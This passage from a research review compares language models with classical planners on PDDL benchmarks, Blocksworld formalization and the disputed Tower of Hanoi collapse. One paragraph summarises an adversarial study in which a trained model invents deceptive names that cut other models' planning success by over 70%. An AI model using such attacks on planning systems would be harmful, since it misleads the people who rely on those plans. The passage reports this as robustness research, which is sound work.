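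Gemini 3.1 Pro leads by only 11 tasks, and its lead depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, one of the eight domains, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253, the sum of the best scores in each domain. Every model in the table dates from early 2026 or before, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

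### One rule for any number of spanners

The totals hide large differences between domains. Each score below is out of 45.

| Domain | What the solver must do | Largest task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 474 spanners | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some gluten-free | 284 children | 44 | 38 | 23 |
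| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 470 passengers | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 477 blocks | 34 | 21 | 29 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 49 vehicles | 30 | 27 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 899 tiles | 25 | 10 | 21 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 29 rovers | 16 | 14 | 31 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto target squares | 78 boxes | 15 | 15 | 22 |

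The language models did best where one simple rule works at every size. In Spanner, the agent walks one way towards the gate and can't go back, and each spanner works only once, so the agent should pick up every spanner it passes. LAMA solved only 15 of these tasks. Like many planners, it estimates the distance to the goal partly by ignoring what actions use up, so it counts a single spanner as enough for all the nuts.

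Childsnack has a similar trap. Allergic children need sandwiches made with gluten-free bread and fillings, but a planner can mistakenly use up those ingredients in ordinary sandwiches. Making the gluten-free sandwiches first avoids the problem, whether there are 4 children or 284.

Sokoban has no such rule, and each layout needs its own careful search. All the language models did worse than Scorpion Maidu here.

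Failures in Miconic, a lift domain, are harder to explain, because carrying passengers one at a time works. All three planners solved all 45 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine, probably because the plans are so long. LAMA's plans for this domain have up to 1,438 steps, and one wrong step ruins a plan. If a model's mistakes were independent, it would have to get 99.93% of its steps right to complete a 1,000-step plan half the time. GPT-5 produced one valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps, so a language model can produce plans this long, but not reliably.

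The failed spy plans had the same weakness, a sound outline with a missing step. The 2025 dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle also concerned whether this kind of error counts as a failure to plan.

### The same tasks with random names

As a control, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names in all 360 tasks with random strings and gave the tasks to the models again. This obfuscation makes no difference to the classical planners.

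| Language model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

All the models do better with meaningful names, but the best one loses little without them, although it wrote much longer reasoning to get there. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), QwQ-32B, a smaller open reasoning model, also did very well on Blocksworld with both ordinary and disguised names.

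Some scores rose when random strings replaced the ordinary names. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 30 to 34 solved tasks in Transport, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 35 to 39 in Blocksworld. Random strings are unlikely to make a task easier, so these rises roughly show how much a score can vary by chance when each model has only one attempt. A difference of three or four tasks within a domain therefore means little.

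The kind of replacement name matters too. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested whether models could work out the state of a game several moves ahead from its written rules. Renaming lowered scores slightly. Ordinary dictionary words did the most harm, apparently because their everyday meanings clashed with the rules, and random strings did the least. If the same holds for planning, Corrêa and colleagues chose one of the less harmful kinds of renaming.

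Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for the names that most disrupt planning by language models. They trained a small language model to give every action, fact and object a deceptive name, leaving the rest of the description unchanged. Another model then tried to plan with those names. The small model earned a reward when the plan failed, and a further reward for names far in meaning from the originals. These names cut planning success by more than 70%, even with methods designed to make planning more robust.

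A classical planner would solve all of these tasks exactly as before, so the result shows a real weakness in the language models, one that an attacker could exploit. But the training searched for the names that do the most damage, so a 70% drop is close to a worst case. The test also doesn't separate two kinds of failure, because a model could either plan badly or fall back on the everyday meaning of a misleading word. Random strings have no everyday meaning, so they are a better test of whether a model can plan from the rules alone.

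### Memory or search?

The four disguised domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised were Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. If remembered methods were doing most of the work, its score should have dropped far more in the four domains it didn't recognise. It lost seven tasks in each group:

| Domains | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| The four that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | 104 | 97 |
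| The four that it didn't recognise | 141 | 134 |

The model's success doesn't depend on identifying the domain, which is good evidence against simple recall. But a model might still use a general strategy from its training, such as collecting every tool before a step that can't be undone.

A model that has only learned habits specific to its training domains can still appear to plan well. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 40,000 tasks and solutions from ten domains of the 2023 competition, six of which are also in Corrêa and colleagues' test. On new tasks from the same ten domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid, but it produced no valid plans on 500 tasks from two other domains.

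Testing this model only on new tasks from familiar domains would have suggested that it could plan. The model was tiny by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about Gemini. But the failure does show that new tasks are a weak control when the domain is well known, as all eight of Corrêa and colleagues' domains are. Their obfuscated tasks are a stronger control, and newly invented domains would be stronger still.

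It is also unclear how much the best models search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often followed a well-known recipe, putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block and never requires comparing two possible moves, so a model that follows it mainly needs to keep careful track of where the blocks are.

LAMA has no recipe for Blocksworld and must search for a plan, which helps explain why it solved only 28 Blocksworld tasks. Choosing a method that fits the problem is a useful planning skill, but it differs from searching among many possibilities when no good method is available. Sokoban is a much better test of that kind of search.

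### Writing a description instead of a plan

People who need a reliable plan can have a language model translate the problem into PDDL, then use a classical planner to find the plan. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with having the model plan directly and adds a third approach.

Suppose six numbered blocks stand in two stacks, odd numbers in one and even in the other, with the lowest number at the top of each. The goal is to put block 5 on block 2.

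- A *planner* writes the actions. It lifts block 1 off block 3 and puts it down, lifts block 3 off block 5 and puts it down, then picks up block 5 and stacks it on block 2. That makes six actions.
- A *formalizer* writes the starting facts and the goal. Block 1 is on 3, 3 is on 5, and 5 is on the table. Block 2 is on 4, 4 is on 6, and 6 is on the table. Blocks 1 and 2 have nothing on them, and the hand is empty. A classical planner then uses these nine facts to find the six actions.
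- A *higher-order formalizer* writes a short program that produces the nine facts. Its main rule is that block *i* is on block *i* + 2 if that block exists, and otherwise on the table.

If the stacks contain 10,000 blocks and the goal is to put the lowest odd-numbered block on top of block 2, the plan has 10,000 actions and the formal description has 10,003 starting facts. Only one number in the program changes.

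The plan and the description are about equally long, but the steps of a plan depend on one another. A formalizer can copy each fact separately, while a planner has to keep track of a world that changes with every action. The number of possible states grows extremely quickly with the size of the problem. A single tower of 100 blocks can stand in 100! different orders, a number with 158 digits.

Jiang and colleagues generated 200 Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. When the models wrote the plans themselves, all three solved 20% or fewer of the problems by 30 blocks. When Gemini 3 Flash instead translated the problems into a formal language for a solver, it was correct every time, up to 100 blocks. Qwen, using the same method, stayed above 70%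 up to 80 blocks but fell to 30% at 100.

Qwen made mistakes when it was given too much text at once, typically adding extra starting facts and leaving out goals. When Jiang and colleagues gave it one sentence at a time and combined the results, it got every 100-block description right.

The classical planner ran out of time on large problems, so Jiang and colleagues scored those problems without finished plans, counting a success when a model's description exactly matched the correct one. Every Blocksworld problem has a solution, so a correct description guarantees that a plan exists, but a planner still has to find it. The three planners in Corrêa and colleagues' test solved at most 29 of 45 Blocksworld tasks in half an hour each. The comparison therefore shows that these models translate large problems far better than they solve them, but not that the combined system would produce a plan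 for 100 blocks.

Ordinary formalizing also breaks down when a short text describes a large problem, as in the example with 10,000 blocks. Jiang and colleagues wrote 270 such problems in four domains. Direct planning scored close to zero, and ordinary formalizers often got much worse as the problems grew. The two newer models scored perfectly when they wrote a program instead, because a loop in the program can reproduce the regular pattern in the text. A warehouse inventory might have such a pattern, but the program would have to list an irregular arrangement fact by fact.

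In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) told three reasoning models to write a formal program and leave the solving to it. In 85% of cases, the models worked on the solution anyway before writing the program. About 9% of the programs that ran contained at least part of the model's own answer, including any mistakes in it.

The models did the least solving when they translated Blocksworld into PDDL. Only 51% of their reasoning traces contained any solving, and it made up about 4% of the text. This is probably partly because a PDDL problem file has room for the starting state and the goal but not for a plan. An exact match with a correct file is therefore fairly good evidence that a model translated the problem without solving it.

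Formalizing also holds up better when the names in a problem are changed. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), scores for direct planning collapsed on a renamed version of Blocksworld, while scores for formalizing barely fell. However, adding constraints to larger Blocksworld problems cut the scores of the strong DeepSeek models by more than half.

### Why two studies of one puzzle disagree

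Two 2026 studies asked language models for a complete Blocksworld plan in one answer. Corrêa and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 45 tasks with up to 477 blocks, and it solved 34. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested mostly failed at 30 blocks.

Model choice probably explains part of the gap, because Corrêa and colleagues tested large models, while "Flash" is Google's and DeepSeek's label for smaller, cheaper ones. But DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, solved 19 of the 45 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28. It would be a little surprising if much newer models, even small ones, did so much worse.

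The input format also differs. Corrêa and colleagues described each task in PDDL, while Jiang and colleagues used sentences such as "block 8 is on top of block 35". This difference can't matter much, because Gemini 3 Flash translated all the English descriptions into PDDL without a mistake.

The instructions are a more plausible cause. Corrêa and colleagues gave two complete worked examples, but Jiang and colleagues' planning prompt has only a short sample of the output format, which doesn't match the puzzle's rules. The sample uses an action called "pick-up" with two blanks, for a block and a hand, while the rules call the action "pickup" and give it one blank. The prompt tells the model to follow the rules exactly, but a model that copied the sample would write an invalid plan for a puzzle of any size. Counting the rejected plans that contain "pick-up" with two blanks would show how much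 the mismatch matters.

The formalizers had more help than the models asked to plan. Their Blocksworld prompt lists detailed requirements for a correct file, and for the compact descriptions they also had a second round to correct their draft. Some of the gap in results between planning and formalizing may therefore come from the prompts.

The last difference is that Jiang and colleagues report success at each number of blocks, while Corrêa and colleagues give one total for all sizes. A total of 34 doesn't show how large the solved tasks were. Bohnet and colleagues read the earlier version of the results as showing valid plans for up to 477 blocks and 1,194 steps. But 477 is the number of blocks in the largest task in the set, and 1,194 is the length of the longest Blocksworld plan that LAMA found.

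If a third of the 45 tasks were small, DeepSeek-R1 could have solved its 19 by solving all of those and a few others. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34, so about three-quarters of the tasks would have to be small for it to have solved only small ones, which is unlikely in a set that goes up to 477 blocks.

The number of blocks is also a poor guide to difficulty. In one of Jiang and colleagues' 100-block problems, only 22 blocks start on top of another block, and the goal requires 37 to be on top of another. Putting the 22 on the table takes 44 actions and building the goal stacks takes 74, so 118 actions are enough. Corrêa and colleagues report several valid plans of more than 200 steps. Jiang and colleagues' problems therefore don't look harder than theirs, which again suggests that the models and the prompt matter more than the puzzles.

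Nobody has separated these two causes. Running Gemini 3 Flash on Jiang and colleagues' problems with Corrêa and colleagues' prompt would separate them. If the score stayed near 20% at 30 blocks, model size would be the better explanation.

### How much time the planner gets

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested whether Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans were as short as possible. Each tower contains only one goal block, so the shortest plan is easy to calculate. Each block on top of a goal block takes two actions to remove, and each goal block after the first takes two actions to move into place.

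In one series, the number of towers, their height and the number of goal blocks all grow together. The simplest problem has 50 blocks, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has only 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions. The model's main difficulty is working out the towers from a shuffled list of facts.

In another series, the towers stayed low while the number of goal blocks rose, and Gemini 3 Pro solved some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. It also solved many problems in a disguised version, which replaces blocks and towers with the nodes and links of an abstract graph. In that version, it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in this series but only 21% with a shortest plan, although Bohnet and colleagues conclude that its plans follow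 the shortest possible length almost perfectly.

The series is also easy for the model, because clearing one tower never interferes with another. When each tower held two goal blocks, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

LAMA failed beyond about 25 goal blocks, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved nothing. But these classical planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed. The result shows that Gemini found a good method that the planners lack, without being told that the towers were independent. It doesn't show the planners' limits, because a planner that needs two minutes to solve a problem is counted as failing, just like one that would never solve it.

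*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more lopsided result. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all 48 tasks in Blocksworld and all 48 in Grippers, where a robot carries objects between rooms. With a limit of 300 seconds, the planner OPTIC solved 22 Blocksworld tasks and 31 Grippers tasks, and Fast Downward solved 13 and 7.

These figures don't support a general conclusion about planners. Fan and colleagues chose complex problems to strain the planners, but they don't give the problems' sizes or Fast Downward's settings. The settings matter a great deal because Fast Downward is a toolkit with many search methods, and LAMA is one of its configurations. A setting that requires the shortest plan can fail on a problem that another setting solves in seconds. The perfect score does show that GPT-5.2 could plan reliably on those 96 tasks, which is a large improvement on the failures with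 five-block problems in 2023.

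## Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing: a disputed collapse

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. They made each puzzle larger by raising a single number, *N*. Past a certain size, every model's success rate fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that current reasoning models may be running into fundamental barriers. Newspapers covered the paper, which later appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Critics replied that the test itself had caused much of the collapse.

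### Four puzzles with one number each

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones face each other across a gap and have to swap sides. A checker may slide into the gap or jump over one checker of the other colour, but it can't move backwards.

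In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld in which the blocks start in two stacks and must end up interleaved in one.

| Puzzle | What *N* counts | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
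| River Crossing | Pairs of actor and agent | Rises roughly in step with *N* |
| Blocksworld | Blocks | Rises roughly in step with *N* |

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 with and without extended reasoning, and compared DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, with the chat model DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, working from a single prompt without tools. A simulator checked every move and accepted valid solutions of any length.

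"The Illusion of Thinking" describes three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, models that answered without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the answer early and then kept working. In one example with two disks, which takes three moves, the model wrote down the correct solution and then went through it six more times before answering. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles, both kinds scored zero.

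### The sizes at which models failed

Claude 3.7 with long working solved the five-disk Hanoi puzzle (31 moves) almost every time. The reasoning models still solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves (roughly six or seven disks). With eight or more disks (at least 255 moves), almost none of the solutions that Claude tried in its working were correct. Shojaee and colleagues report complete failure, with or without long working, above 15 disks in Hanoi and above 40 blocks in Blocksworld.

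Claude went wrong much sooner in River Crossing. It failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings, after about four valid moves. In Hanoi with ten disks, its first mistake often came around move 100. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. This is doubtful for three pairs, since the puzzle of three jealous husbands and their wives has the same structure and is centuries old.

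The paper is also known for two other results. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which accuracy collapsed, their reasoning got shorter, even though they were far below their token limits. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues also put a complete procedure for solving Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. They expected this to be much easier than finding a solution, but accuracy collapsed at about the same size.

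### Can the answer fit?

To move ten disks in Tower of Hanoi, a solver has to move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the nine on top of it. So each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one: 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on.

Tower of Hanoi can be solved without planning. On every other move, starting with the first, the smallest disk moves one step around the pegs, always in the same direction. Each move in between is forced, because only one legal move leaves the smallest disk in place. With three disks, the smallest goes to the third peg, then the middle, the first and the third again, with one forced move between each. A larger tower therefore tests whether a model can apply an easy rule over many moves without making a mistake.

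The prompt requires the full list of moves, each written as three numbers in brackets. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that each move takes 10 tokens, and *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) estimates about 8.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 8 per move | Tokens at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 248 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 2,550 |
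| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 262,136 | 327,670 |

Shojaee and colleagues let Claude and the DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A complete answer for 13 or more disks doesn't fit within that limit, so the critics are right that the zero scores at those sizes don't measure planning ability.

But the collapse started at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes up only about 4% of the limit. Khan and colleagues point out that the model's working, which they put at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately hard puzzles, also counts toward the limit. Even with that working included, a ten-disk answer would take about 30,000 tokens, less than half the limit.

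Lawsen's position on this changed. The first version of the comment, mostly written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, assumed that a model wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step, so seven disks would take about 82,000 tokens. Readers replied that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. In an earlier abstract, still online as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, the Hanoi runs "systematically exceed" the limits at the sizes where models failed, but in the revised version they only "risk exceeding" them.

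In the revised comment, Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop. As evidence, he cites a model's answer, posted on social media, that broke off "to avoid making this too long", but one answer can't show how often this happened.

The positions of the first errors are evidence against early stopping as the main cause. A list that only stopped early would contain no wrong moves, but Claude's ten-disk lists often went wrong about a tenth of the way through. The models also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 15 disks, although they got past move 100 with eight. This could happen if models skip the careful working when a task looks long and then write a careless list. Shojaee and colleagues recorded the type of each failure, so counting the lists that stopped early and those with illegal moves would show how much early stopping matters.

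### A smooth decline that looks like a cliff

Suppose a model gets each Hanoi move right 99.7% of the time, whatever the size of the tower. It would solve about 91% of five-disk puzzles, 83% with six disks, 68% with seven, 46% with eight, 22% with nine and 5% with ten. Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate because it roughly doubles the number of moves. On a graph against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the accuracy per move stays the same.

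Khan and colleagues criticise the Apple paper for leaving out this comparison. They calculate that a model that is right on 99.99% of its moves would solve a 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time. They also criticise the paper for omitting error margins. With 25 attempts at each size, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 13%.

A constant rate of careless mistakes doesn't quite fit the results, though. If Claude typically made its first mistake around move 100, its error rate would be about 1% per move, and it would fail more than a quarter of five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. So mistakes seem to become more likely in longer answers, as they did in the maze tests described with the spy story.

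Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for this. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier text when it chooses each token. They suggest that attention is always slightly off, and that in long, repetitive text the small deviations add up until they pass a threshold and the model writes a wrong token.

Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. In the simple case where *q* is 2, it becomes

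accuracy = 1 − *e*<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>

where *c* is the length of the task. Short tasks come out near 100%. For very long ones, doubling the length cuts accuracy to about a quarter. The two accounts predict different curves even if both start from a success rate of 50% at seven disks:

| Disks | Same chance of error on every move | Accumulating deviations (*q* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | Nearly 100% |
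| 6 | 71% | 94% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 25% | 16% |
| 9 | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 1% |

The last column is closer to Claude's results, with almost no failures at five disks and a steep fall in accuracy soon after. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight kinds of task, including Hanoi, using DeepSeek-R1 and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The formula matched the measured accuracy closely on several tasks, but was off in some cases and failed completely in one.

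They present it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. It would also explain why giving the models the procedure didn't help. If the models make their mistakes while carrying out the steps, telling them the steps would help little. Under either explanation, the models still fail users who need a correct list of 1,023 moves.

### Hanoi in short stages

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed output limits as a factor by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for the next moves. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks.

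The technology news site The Decoder describes the results as reasonably good up to seven disks. From about eight, the model failed consistently, much as the Apple team had found, so shortage of space can't be the main cause at that size. But a staged run with eight disks still needs 255 correct moves in a row, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model had no plan or made a mistake in carrying one out.

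Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model take turns, sharing a record of the moves so far. The pair began to struggle with four disks, a puzzle that can be solved in only 15 moves. They rarely made an illegal move, but in most failed trials they went back and forth without finishing, much as GPT-4o's spy kept turning between the gun and the key.

This looks more like a failure of planning than a copying error, but the set-up may have made it more likely. The correct direction to move the smallest disk depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even, and two copies of the model that used opposite directions would keep undoing each other's moves.

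In the staged runs, too, the model used more tokens per request as the tower grew, and fewer at the sizes it couldn't solve. Lawsen's explanation of the drop, that the model avoids long answers, is less convincing because each request asked for only a few moves. Khan and colleagues compare the drop to a person giving up on planning thousands of moves in their head. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues likewise think the model uses fewer tokens when it judges a puzzle too hard to solve. These explanations are guesses, because none of the experiments directly measures what the model estimates. But when two copies of the model took turns, they kept using many tokens on puzzles they never solved.

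### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. According to the comment, Shojaee and colleagues tested six or more pairs with a boat for three people and scored the models' failures as failures of reasoning. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that a two-seat boat can take at most three pairs across and a three-seat boat at most five, while a boat with four or more seats can take any number.

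The appendix to the Apple paper specifies a three-seat boat for up to five pairs, the most that can cross in it, but the main text also uses that boat for larger numbers of pairs. Six pairs cannot cross, so a score of zero at that size doesn't measure planning ability. Running a solver program, as Wang and Kreminski did on their spy maps, would have revealed the mistake.

The impossible puzzles don't account for all the failures Apple reported, because Claude already failed with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which is solvable. A transcript in the paper shows how such a failure can happen even with two pairs. The model rejects legal crossings because it loses track of which agents are still on the bank. It then accepts a plan as correct even though the plan leaves one actor with the other's agent. The solution takes only five crossings, so its length doesn't explain the mistake.

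Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested it ten times on each puzzle, using only solvable puzzles with two to four seats and two to 100 pairs. It reliably solved 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because one rule works for any number of pairs: two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Nobody is separated from their own agent. With *N* pairs, this takes 2*N* − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs.

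The model had the most trouble with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat. Five pairs is the most that a three-seat boat can get across, and only a few sequences of crossings work. So the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty unless the boat size stays the same. Shojaee and colleagues changed both at once, using two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for more.

The 197 correct crossings also show that a model can write a long list without an error, at least when the pattern is simple. Each crossing differs from the last only in which pair is named, but in Hanoi the model has to keep track of what is on each peg.

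### Writing a program instead of the moves

Lawsen also changed the task, asking the models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, for lack of money.

The result shows that the models can write a program that solves Hanoi, but they could have reproduced it from memory, because it is a few lines long and appears in many programming textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues had already given the models the procedure and seen them fail. Both experiments therefore indicate that the models had the method but could not carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves.

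Khan and colleagues at Pfizer argue that the collapse comes from a lack of tools, not of reasoning. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the River Crossing puzzle with five pairs and a three-seat boat. Without tools, it failed and in some attempts declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it solved the same puzzle, usually by writing a breadth-first search, the method that solves the spy maps.

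They then tried 20 pairs and four seats, a puzzle too large for such a search. GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning, used Python to carry out a plausible but wrong plan and didn't notice the error. o4-mini also began with a wrong plan, but it found the mistake when it simulated the plan, and it switched to moving the pairs across two at a time.

These few conversations don't establish a success rate, and 20 pairs with four seats is an easier puzzle than five pairs with three once the solver sees the trick. The five-pair comparison is more useful because only the tools changed. It supports letting a model run code to solve such puzzles, but it doesn't refute the finding that the same model without code fails at a puzzle that a short program can solve.

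The false claims of impossibility are another reason to keep some impossible puzzles in a test. A model that called every three-seat puzzle with more than four pairs impossible would be wrong at five pairs and right at six, but the Apple scoring would give it zero for both. Crediting a correct "impossible" at six and penalizing a wrong one at five would reveal this pattern.

Whether it matters that models fail to write out the moves themselves depends partly on how well people do. Khan and colleagues fault the Apple team (Shojaee and colleagues) for reporting no human results. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM that otherwise welcomes the paper, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replies that people invented computers to solve large, tedious problems correctly. By that standard, a language model passes if it writes and runs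 a program but fails if it lists the moves from memory. The Apple team tested only whether models could list the moves without a program.

### The same puzzles with newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with six reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The nine puzzles included Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small versions but fell sharply, often by more than 50%, past a size that varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and success on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

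Utsho and colleagues read the sharp falls as a sign of how the models work. They hypothesize that a model following an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one relying on rules of thumb should fail abruptly. Their own formula for Hanoi undermines this hypothesis. It gives the chance of solving a puzzle with *n* disks as *p* to the power of 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1, where *p* is the chance of getting one move right. For any fixed *p* below 1, this falls steeply as *n* grows, so a model that followed the correct algorithm with occasional slips would also appear to collapse.

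They define the collapse point as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, which has a similar weakness because even a gently falling curve has such a point. Plotting the logarithm of the success rate against the number of moves would be more informative. Independent errors would give a straight line, and a real change in the model's behaviour would appear as a bend.

The evidence that models can't carry out long plans by hand has also weakened since 2025. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a 1,729-step lift plan, longer than the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk tower, though this is only one plan.

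OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since Utsho and colleagues ran their tests, and these would probably manage taller towers. But each added disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that made one hundredth as many mistakes per move would get only six or seven disks further before its success rate fell to the same level.

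## What happens to token cost as problems grow

In the Tower of Hanoi, the answer itself gets long as the problem grows. Most other test problems have much shorter answers, and their cost comes mainly from the reasoning that a reasoning model writes before answering. Customers pay for this reasoning and it counts toward the model's token limit, so its length affects both the bill and the score.

### The bill for three stories

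Wang and Kreminski recorded roughly how many tokens and seconds each attempt at their original stories took:

| Model | Spy story | Spy story with feedback | Aladdin | Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2,500 (20 s) | 12,000 (90 s) | 10,000 (100 s) | 8,000 (70 s) |
| Claude 3.7 | 2,900 (30 s) | 8,900 (80 s) | 14,000 (145 s) | 15,000 (150 s) |
| o1-mini | 2,700 (30 s) | 15,000 (70 s) | 7,000 (30 s) | 6,000 (30 s) |
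| GPT-4o | 900 (10 s) | 5,000 (20 s) | 2,000 (15 s) | 3,000 (20 s) |
| Claude 3.5 | 850 (5 s) | 4,500 (25 s) | 2,200 (11 s) | 1,650 (8.5 s) |

o1 used four times as many tokens on Aladdin as on the spy story, and Claude 3.7 nearly five times as many. Aladdin's shortest plan is longer (12 steps against 7), but that explains only part of the difference, since o1's cost per step rose from about 360 tokens to about 830. On the six-step Western it was about 1,330. Working out motives and conflicts apparently takes more writing than finding a route. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which don't write long working, used far fewer tokens on the two harder stories and almost never solved them.

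The token totals probably include the prompt, because GPT-3.5 used about 2,400 tokens in five seconds on the spy story, which is much faster than such a model normally generates text.

With feedback, the spy story took three to six times as many tokens. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) reports a similar increase for eight models on spatial puzzles. Solving the puzzles step by step took more than five times as many tokens as answering in one go, and letting the models undo moves roughly doubled the count again. The extra tokens didn't reliably improve accuracy.

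Wang and Kreminski's feedback figures cover only successful attempts. This hardly matters for the original story, where the five models in the table failed only once in total. On a large map it would matter a great deal, because a model could keep sending the spy back and forth between the gun and the key without finishing, and the figures would leave out the tokens it used.

Wang and Kreminski published success rates but no token counts for the larger versions of the stories. A rough calculation suggests how token use grows when the model gets feedback. At every step, the model rereads the whole description, including the list of connected cells. Suppose each connection takes 10 tokens to describe. An empty 4 by 4 map has 24 connections, so reading the list at each of 11 steps takes 2,640 tokens. An empty 16 by 16 map has 480 connections, so reading the list at each of 35 steps takes 168,000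 tokens, about 64 times as many, although the plan is only about three times as long. In general, the list grows with the square of the map's width and the number of steps grows with the width, so the total reading grows with the cube of the width. Providers often charge less for text that a model has just read, which reduces the bill.

### Cost per solved problem

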